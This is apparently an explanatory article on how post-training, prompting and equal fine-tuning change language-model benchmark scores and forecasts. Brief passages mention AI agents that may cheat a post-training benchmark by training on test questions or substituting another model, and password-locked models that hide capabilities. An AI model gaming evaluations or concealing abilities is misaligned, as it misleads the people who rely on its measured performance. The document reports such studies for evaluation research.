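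The 25-point estimate of post-training's effect may be too high. METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model and thinks more work would probably have raised the model's score. It also chose tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard to be informative about current agents, and kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates differences between agents of about that strength.

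METR's 8-point estimate for the effect of its own work may be too low. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks may also be less similar to what OpenAI had trained for, which would leave more room for easy gains.

METR tentatively concluded that a model already competently trained as an agent is hard to improve much further. Later work makes this doubtful for long tasks. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but UK AISI's cyber agents kept improving far beyond that, and Fulcrum Research's notes and handoffs greatly raised scores on its poetry task. The 25-point figure comes from GPT-4, which predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train long reasoning, so it is a poor guide to current models.

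### Habits that change a score

Some of post-training's effect on a score, such as the part that comes from better answer formatting, has little to do with knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), instruction-tuned models kept to the required format better than base models and scored higher at chess. Format may also explain part of a gap that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on MATH-500, where the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% as a base model and 57.5% after Alibaba's post-training. The 7-billion-parameter version rose much less, from 64.6% to 77.1%.

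Post-training can also lower a score by making a model less willing to answer. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it knows the answers, which is one reason for evaluators to use the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Persistence matters mostly for agents. METR advises that a little training can stop an agent from quitting early, which implies that some post-training gains on long tasks come from increased effort.

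Post-training also teaches models to use tools. OpenAI had trained the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to call tools in a fixed syntax, whereas METR had to show the base model examples of how an agent writes its actions.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the test's token limit, scores fell because models ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. But longer reasoning doesn't always raise scores. Two models called L1, which were trained to write less, scored about as well as R1-Distill on MATH-500. Longer answers were also more likely to be wrong, perhaps because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes.

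### Retesting the gains from reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many groups reported that a modest amount of reinforcement learning had made small models much better at mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues checked how much of the improvement remained when the models were tested carefully.

They first measured the noise by running nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices of words. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Scores varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, a 40-question competition. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. For several of the models they reviewed, the reported results came from five runs or fewer.

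Then they retested published models with standard software, using ten random seeds for the small tests and settings tuned for each model. Most of the gains over R1-Distill disappeared, and only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10–15% on several tests, but in the retest the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from.

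Reinforcement learning improved base models more. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although Alibaba's Instruct version reached 82.9%. The same training raised the AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 28.0%, but the AIME 2025 score only from 8.7% to 8.8%. The researchers saw this pattern in other models too, and interpret it as overfitting to the older test. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions carried over better to the newer test. OpenThinker, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025.

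These results show that a 10-point gain on a 30-question test can come from measurement error alone. But all of these models are small, and academic groups trained many of them on modest budgets, so the results don't rule out a larger effect from reinforcement learning at the scale of a frontier laboratory.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a related problem in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning from 2025. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the model before training than Alibaba or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Correct formatting, better extraction of answers, the recommended temperature and a few worked examples could have produced much of the reported gain without any training. This check isn't fully independent of the one by Hochlehnert and colleagues,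 since Prabhu worked on both.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, one of those seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models with reinforcement learning and varied what earned a reward. In some runs they rewarded correct answers, as is normal. In others they rewarded the model's own most common answer, any answer in the requested box, answers known to be wrong, or answers chosen by a coin flip.

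After 300 training steps, rewards for correct answers had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Rewards for wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, rewards for correct answers had a clearer advantage, and the other kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and sometimes got worse.

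Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from using code more often. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of the answers with code right and 28% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Averaged across the kinds of reward, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model had switched from words to code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did worse with code than without, and it improved by switching from code to words.

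Prompting alone could produce some of the same effect. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points. The size of the training gain therefore depends heavily on the starting score.

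| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, no training | 49.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard test, no training | 64.3 |
| Answer begins with the Python sentence, no training | 64.4 |
| Placeholder text in the prompt, no training | 68.8 |
| Random rewards | 70.8 |
| Correct rewards | 78.5 |

The gain from correct rewards falls from 29 points to 14 when measured from 64.3% instead of 49.4%, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21 to 6.5. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained models, because a better prompt might have raised their scores too. The team also says its results hold with several prompts. Still, training with correct rewards beats the best prompt by about 10 points, and training with random rewards beats it by only 2.

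The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token. They calculate that clipping biases training towards whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed it, runs improved or worsened by chance.

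Other researchers disagree. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists two rival explanations. One is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that strong models benefit because fewer of their sampled answers are wrong, so random rewards do less damage. The review describes the question as open.

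Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that contamination can't be the only reason random rewards raise scores. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. Early copies barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once the model had entered mid-training, a stage near the end that uses more carefully selected data, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

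One experiment trained a model on random tokens in place of questions, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Random tokens can't have taught the model arithmetic facts, so the training must have changed how the model used what it had already learned.

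These are mostly results for the luckiest runs. In another experiment, the best of 16 training runs on the same stored answers raised a mid-training copy's score from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A group that trained just once could therefore have reported a very large gain or almost none.

The most useful result for a forecaster is that two copies of OLMo both scored 3.5% before training, but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The difference could not have been predicted from their initial scores. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, recommends that anyone who wants to credit a gain to a new training method test it on several model families and include a run with meaningless rewards as a control.

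### Why an older model won at chess

Post-training can also make an ability harder to see. Slatton (2023) reported that GPT-4 lost badly to a very weak chess program, even with detailed prompts and descriptions of the board. On the day OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a smaller model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, Slatton estimated that it played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting Slatton rated at 1700.

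The gap was still there a year later, in November 2024, when the blogger dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes how only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well, while newer chat models lost.

Dynomight then found prompts that recovered most of the missing ability. According to Willison (2024), GPT-4o improved most when the prompt included three examples of positions with valid moves and had the model repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. Repeating the moves put the game back into the format of a written record. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI's models had learned chess from written game records, and that a chat conversation looks too different from those records to bring the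 skill out. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

By zero-shot scores, OpenAI's models got much worse at chess between 2023 and 2024, but three examples and a better format nearly eliminate the decline. This is good evidence for coaching models before comparing them, but poor evidence about the effect of post-training. GPT-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct don't share a base model, and Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, points out that the older one is itself instruction-tuned. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much chess was in each model's training data. Willison also notes that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess, so they may have had little hidden ability to recover.

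### Post-training as elicitation

Nathan Lambert offers a general explanation for results like these in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviours that the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than they do from a new chassis.

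The natural way to test this idea is to compare successive releases built on the same base model, but outsiders often have to guess which releases share one, as METR did with GPT-4 Turbo. The clearest public examples are from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, and that a larger base model was still to come. Lambert's group raised the average score of its open model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

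If Lambert is right, large gains should need little data. Lambert cites a project that fine-tuned a model on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples and got most of its improvement near the start. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems later did far better. A stronger base model should gain more from the same post-training, and good prompts should recover part of the gain without any training, as the Python sentence did for Qwen. It would also follow, though Lambert doesn't say so, that improvements should slow as developers use up what one base model can offer, then speed up again with the next.

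The main objection is that post-training also teaches skills. Lambert accepts that it can, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, since some version of almost anything may have appeared in pretraining. That makes the view hard to refute. Lambert also counts mid-training as post-training, and Mao and colleagues found that OLMo's response to random rewards changed sharply at that stage. Someone who counts mid-training as late pretraining could describe the same gains as new learning.

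Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, saw its results as strong support for the elicitation view but doubted the view would last. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* singles out o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, because it searched the web in a way that no earlier model had and that would be difficult to write out by hand as training examples. Lambert guessed that post-training used 1–3% of the total computation for o3's predecessor, o1, and 10–30% for o3, and expected models to learn new behaviours as that share grew. The random-reward experiments used far less computation than these models' post-training, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how much of a frontier model's latest improvement was already in its base model.

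## Giving every model the same coaching before the test

Developers rarely disclose how well they prepared a model for a particular test, so a forecaster can't simply subtract the effect of preparation from the score. Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary testing to an exam that some students do well in because their earlier courses happened to cover similar questions. The alternative, train-before-test, makes preparation equal by fine-tuning every model on the same examples before the test.

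### Why equal coaching should make scores more stable

Models differ widely in how well prepared they are for a given test, and a badly prepared model has more to gain from coaching than a well-prepared one. With enough coaching, all the models should therefore approach the same maximum level of preparation, and the remaining differences should reflect ability. A forecaster also has to assume that ability grows more regularly than preparation. This is plausible, because preparation can jump whenever a developer changes its training data, while ability presumably depends more on the scale of training.

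A simple formula shows what the argument requires. Let p be a model's preparation, between 0 and 1, and suppose that coaching closes a share k of the distance to the maximum. Preparation becomes

p′ = p + k(1 − p),

and the difference between two models shrinks from p₁ − p₂ to (1 − k)(p₁ − p₂). If two models start at 0.90 and 0.25, coaching with k = 0.5 leaves a difference of 0.33, while k = 0.9 leaves less than 0.07.

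The coaching therefore has to be strong enough, or much of the original difference will survive. It also has to work well on every model. If k is 0.9 for the well-prepared model but only 0.5 for the other, they end at 0.99 and 0.63, which is further apart than if k were 0.5 for both. The effect of coaching must also be consistent. If a different data set or random seed raises k from 0.8 to 0.9, the badly prepared model's preparation rises by 0.075 and the other's by only 0.01, so coaching adds noise that mostly affects the models it was meant to help. Finally, the formula holds only if coaching leaves ability unchanged, which may not be true of long training.

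### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much unequal preparation can distort a trend. They define "training on the test task" as using any knowledge about a test's tasks during training. This differs from training on the test's own questions, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. For example, the developers of Qwen included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures by checking how trial mixtures affected benchmark scores.

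Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the researchers divided 56 base models into those from before and after November 2023. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation to the results:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at r, the level of random guessing, until log C reaches the point of emergence cₑ. It then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute. ε is the part of accuracy the equation doesn't explain.

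The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions.

| Test | Difference between newer and older models before coaching (points) | After coaching (points) | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
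| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | 0.901 | 0.958 |

Neither of the remaining differences is statistically significant. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the equation explains, so the unexplained share fell from 5.7% to 1.1% on MMLU and from 9.9% to 4.2% on GSM8K. Forecasters want this kind of stability, but these figures describe how well a curve fits models the researchers had already tested, which is easier than predicting the score of a model left out of the fit.

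Extrapolating from the older models' uncoached GSM8K scores would have underestimated the newer models' scores by about 19 points at equal compute. A forecaster who drew a trend line from the older models to the newer ones would have counted those 19 points as progress and might have expected similar gains to continue. The researchers also calculated how much the newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute. Giving every model the same coaching cut this improvement to about a sixth.

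For the "before" scores, the researchers put five worked examples in each prompt, as the public leaderboard did at the time. The newer models still led by 7 and 19 points, so a handful of examples is not enough coaching to equalise base models.

#### Recreating the lead on purpose

A lead that fades after fine-tuning could still have a cause other than preparation. To test the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the task data for a single pass. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. After the researchers fully coached both groups, the differences shrank to 0.6 points on each test. This is a good check on the method because they knew that preparation was the only difference between the groups.

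In another experiment, the researchers changed the question format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the MMLU-style training data removed most of both leads. The newer models' lead on MMLU also almost disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Most of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

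Coaching also made ability visible in smaller models. In the older group, MMLU scores first rose above chance at 1.3 × 10²² operations of compute before coaching and at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less, after coaching on 64,000 examples. A straight-line fit of scores against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before coaching and 95% after. Attempts to predict when an ability will emerge start from shifts like these.

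#### Where the coaching was less effective

Coaching closed the gap between older and newer models less consistently on harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, newer models led by 3.6 points before coaching and 2.4 after. On the hardest competition mathematics problems in MATH, they led by 1.6 points before and 1.3 after. All four leads were statistically significant. On GPQA and a set of reasoning puzzles called MuSR, coaching removed almost all of the lead.

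The coaching data may have been a poor match for the tests where the lead remained. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, whereas most of the training questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, coaching reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, no longer significant. The mathematics data contained much less of the formal notation that the MATH problems use. A real difference in ability could also explain part of the remaining lead, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

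The same training recipe also didn't suit every model. Several lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. They included Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and the Qwen 2 models, all from the newer group. The researchers gave these models a lower rate, because identical settings would have damaged some of the newer models and exaggerated the convergence between the two groups. As a check, they let each newer model use the best of five learning rates on MMLU while the older ones kept their original settings. The estimated difference moved only from 0.5 points in favour of the older models to 0.5 in favour of the newer ones.

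The method also depends on saturation, meaning that more task training would make little difference to any model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues see some evidence of saturation in the older models catching up with the newer ones. This is reasonable but slightly circular, since older models would also catch up if the coaching were incomplete and the newer models were somewhat less able.

### Agreement between tests

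If tests rank models differently because the models are unequally prepared, giving every model the same coaching should make the rankings more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined this with 61 models and 24 tests covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each test, using up to 50,000 of the test's training examples. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then compared the resulting 1,464 coached models with the zero-shot originals.

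They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, this time between the rankings from two tests. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

The average τ between tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after coaching. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical tests ranked about 440 of those pairs in opposite orders before coaching and about 220 after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 combinations of two tests. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a test of short factual answers, whose average τ with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

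Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the average only to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. In the smaller comparison by Aali and colleagues, most models' ranks varied more from test to test after prompt optimisation. The stability found in fine-tuned models may therefore not extend to prompt-based coaching.

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the single factor that accounts for the most variation between models across all the tests. It explained 70% of the variation in zero-shot scores and 86% after coaching, or 93% after coaching among the Qwen models alone. The factor rises with pretraining compute, so a forecaster could come close to predicting all 24 coached scores on these tests by extrapolating it.

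#### The effect of model size

Much of this agreement comes from bigger models outscoring smaller ones. Model sizes in the study ranged 200-fold, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size.

| Parameters (billions) | Average τ, zero-shot | Average τ, coached | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 1–2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
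| 2–3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 6–7 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 7–8 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 9–10 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Coaching helps in every row. But among models with 7–8 billion parameters, two coached tests still put only about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Forecasting whether next year's model will beat this year's by a few points is more like comparing these similarly sized models than comparing models of very different sizes.

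The choice of tests also favours the method somewhat. Zhang and colleagues excluded five tests because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve on them with fine-tuning. They excluded another because its zero-shot ranking ran opposite to those of nearly all the other tests, which they attribute to an odd prompt. These choices make sense for a study of what successful coaching does, but someone who applies the method to a new test can't assume the coaching will succeed.

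#### A check that uses no coaching

Fine-tuning might make rankings agree only because the scores then mainly measure how quickly a model learns from fine-tuning. To check this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a connection between the rankings and the models' perplexity before fine-tuning. Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. They calculated it on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 and therefore newer than the models.

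Perplexity before any coaching ranked base models in nearly the same order as their coached test scores did, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that the coached ranking reflects something already present in the models. It also suggests that anyone with access to base models could estimate the coached ranking from perplexity, which takes little compute to measure. This works poorly for instruction-tuned models, for which τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning improves test scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

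When coached scores agree across tests, a trend in one is more likely to hold on the others, which helps a forecaster. But this agreement doesn't show that the trends are smoother over time. The direct evidence for that is the improved fit between scores and compute that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

### Coaching without a training set

Many newer tests come with no training examples. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead coach a model on the test's own questions, without showing it the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, has two stages.

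In the first stage, the model attempts a single question repeatedly and is rewarded for reaching the known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second stage, the model writes 32 responses to each test question. The software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that match it. This helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, the training reinforces mistakes.

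The first stage can be essential. On a medical test that asks which of four conditions a patient has, Wang and Heckel tried the second stage alone with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%, the same as guessing. With both stages, the method raised Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3% and the medical model MedGemma from 69.4% to 86%. After coaching, two small Qwen3 models performed about as well as human doctors on the same test. The test had no training set, and making one would have required expensive work by clinicians.

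Like fine-tuning, the method made models' rankings on different tests more similar. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. Coaching models on the test's own questions could have caused overfitting, so Wang and Heckel coached several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

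#### A 27-point lead that almost vanished

Wang and Heckel then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel coached both the base model and the fine-tuned versions, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Results were similar for a smaller Qwen model. A Llama base model had trailed the version trained with reinforcement learning by 49.4 points on MATH-500, and coaching reduced the gap to 5.8 points.

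The 27-point difference is probably overstated. The "before" scores come from earlier publications, and Hochlehnert and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues had found that papers often report base-model scores that are too low. Better prompts alone might have closed some of the gap. Qwen's mathematics models are also unusually responsive to reinforcement learning, as their gains from random rewards show, although the Llama result suggests that the finding isn't limited to them.

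The method gives the base model a short course of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that many of the fine-tuned versions had already received. The vanishing gap shows that a brief course on the test questions can match almost everything the developers' training achieved. It doesn't show whether such training reveals an existing ability or quickly teaches a new one.

The R1-Distill models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, stayed ahead after coaching, which shows that equal coaching doesn't simply push every model to the same score. They kept their lead even though Wang and Heckel limited each answer to 3,072 tokens, a handicap for models trained to reason at length. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong teacher can add reasoning ability that alignment with the task doesn't supply.

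#### How much the coaching itself can vary

Wang and Heckel's most serious evidence against ordinary train-before-test is that scores depend heavily on the coaching data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection, and its accuracy on AIME and another competition test also varied substantially. With the test-time method, accuracy varied by less than 1 point across three choices of the single labelled question.

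A 16-point variation is almost as large as the 19-point lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed from GSM8K. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the four collections differ in style and quality, while the three labelled questions all came from the same test. A thousand examples is also far fewer than the 600,000 in the earlier study, and more training might have brought the four results closer together.

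Wang and Heckel also made this comparison with only one model. If a better data set raises all models' scores equally, the choice of data set doesn't affect their ranking. Switching to a better one partway through would still distort a trend, because the newer models would appear to have improved suddenly. If some data sets suit some models better than others, the comparison will be biased even when every model is coached on the same data. Finding out whether they do would require coaching several models on each of several data sets.

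### Newer evidence on agents

The three studies cover mostly multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and none tests agents. Wang and Heckel point out that majority voting is poorly suited to writing code, because correct programs can differ in their text, and they leave agents to future work. Two papers from October 2026 test agents that use open models. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects in which an agent edits the code and automatic tests check the result.

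In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave three base models identical fine-tuning and compared the results with published scores for the developers' own post-trained versions.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after identical fine-tuning (%) | After the developer's own post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1 | 60.5 |
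| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2 | 69.2 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and the gaps between them hardly change. Equal coaching therefore corrected very little, perhaps because the developers had already prepared their models about equally well for this kind of work. Yu and colleagues consider three models too few for a precise estimate. They work at NVIDIA, which made the two Nemotron models, and the fine-tuning data was also NVIDIA's. The training used 16.8 billion tokens, about 28 times as many as the mathematics coaching of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, so it was closer to a full stage of post-training than to brief test preparation.

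Yu and colleagues also tested ten base models with a different form of help. Before post-training, base models almost never complete an agent task, because they can't reliably write the commands. The researchers therefore took records of successful runs by leading agents and found the step at which the software first passed its tests. They gave each base model the record up to just before that step and had it continue. They then ranked the models by the share of tasks on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. This ranking nearly matched the ranking of the models' post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although the records came from a separate set of tasks. Scores on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions, had a correlation of −0.39 with the same SWE-bench Verified results.

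This is the best evidence so far that the performance of coached base models can predict that of finished agents, and the ten models include large open ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2. However, the record already contains most of the work, so the test measures whether the model can take the decisive step and gives little evidence of whether it could have reached that point alone.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models less help in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They showed six base models the first three steps of another agent's run on each task, after checking that these steps did not reveal the solution. They also gave a model one hint if it submitted too early and one if it repeated itself. The models got no other help. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 7% to 38% with one scaffold and from 4% to 39% with another, and the two scaffolds'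 rankings of the models correlated at about 0.89.

Strong models still scored clearly above weak ones when the scaffold changed, but individual scores shifted and the top two models swapped places. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.9% with the first scaffold to 33.0% with the second, while Qwen3-30B fell from 7.4% to 4.0%. The format used to record each step mattered even more. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4% when the software wrote each step in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it used a mixture of plain headings and tags. Qin and colleagues also report that the models kept their order after the same light fine-tuning.

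In the paper, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 scored 34.2% and 37.7% with equal coaching. After their developers' own post-training, they scored 49.4% and 74.0% with the standard scaffold. Forecasters had no way to tell from the coached base scores that the gap would grow from 3.5 points to almost 25. Some of the difference probably comes from the scaffold, since Yu and colleagues list a published score of 69.2% for the same Qwen model. But a forecast of what a company will release has to include what the company will add, which equal coaching deliberately leaves out.

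Neither paper covers the leading closed models. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy, which is the main practical obstacle to testing whether the results for open models also hold for the leading closed ones.

### A protocol and what it costs

A tester can coach every model with the same data and settings, or give each model the same resources and adapt the method to it. The first approach is easier to reproduce, but identical settings can harm some models, as the learning-rate problem shows. *PostTrainBench* (2026) takes the second approach, although it is designed to test how well AI agents can post-train other models. Each agent gets a base model, a target test, one H100 processor and ten hours, and chooses its own data and methods. An AI judge checks whether the agent trained on the test questions or substituted another model, and an agent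 that cheated gets the base model's original score. An equal budget should suit a wider range of models, but the results then depend on the coach's skill and luck.

For a forecast from open models, the best compromise is probably to use the same data for everyone, with a small and equal search over settings:

1. Choose the models, including several older ones, and divide the task material into coaching, validation and test questions. Remove close copies of test questions from the coaching set, and match its format to the test, including the number of answer options.
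2. Record each model's score before coaching, with a prompt that suits it.
3. Coach every model on the same examples. Try the same few learning rates for each, and choose between them on the validation questions.
4. Save versions of each model during training and test them on the validation questions. If scores are still rising at the end, the coaching was not sufficient, so continue for all the models.
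5. Repeat the coaching on two or three models with other random seeds and at least one other data set. Add this variation to the uncertainty of every coached score.
6. Coach one older model in advance, then put both the original and the coached copy through the full procedure. If the copy still leads by more than the noise, the procedure isn't removing differences in preparation.
7. Report the scores before and after coaching, the data and computation used, and any models that failed to improve.

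The sixth step is a small version of the control experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Keeping both sets of scores is useful because, as Zhang explains, ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while coached rankings show which adapts best to new data. When a successor appears, the tester should repeat the procedure with the original coaching data, even if better data is available. If the data has to change, the tester should rerun the older models with the new data.

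If there is no training set, the tester can replace the third step with the test-time method, as long as the task has short answers that software can compare. The tester should then hold back half of the questions, as Wang and Heckel did, and check whether the model has collapsed onto one answer.

Wang and Heckel compared the costs for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K.

| Method | Coaching time | Testing time | Total relative to direct testing |
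|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | None | 19 minutes | 1 |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 107 minutes | 19 minutes | 6.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 10 hours | 19 minutes | 32 |

These ratios depend heavily on the set-up. Supervised fine-tuning took a lot of compute because Wang and Heckel used the large mathematics data sets from the earlier study, and a smaller set would take less if scores levelled off sooner. Their direct test sampled 32 answers per question, so coaching would take more compute relative to testing if a tester sampled only one. In the study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of H100 time and testing about 400, a ratio of 25 to 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers can offset some of the compute used for coaching by running fewer tests, since coached rankings on one test carry over better to others. Their results by model size suggest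 that using fewer tests is safer when the models differ greatly in scale.

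## Checking whether coaching revealed ability, added it or missed it

Giving every model the same coaching makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores measure ability the models already had. A coached score is too high if the hints contained the answers or the training taught the task, and too low if the coaching failed to bring out something the model could do. Even an accurate score can mislead a forecaster if the developer's next round of post-training adds an ability that no coaching of the current model could have shown.

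### Hints and training that do the work

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal rule for prompts. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, when testing whether a model can translate single words from French to English, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

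Much real help falls between these cases, so the tester needs to check it. One way is to give the same help to a much weaker model. The results below are invented.

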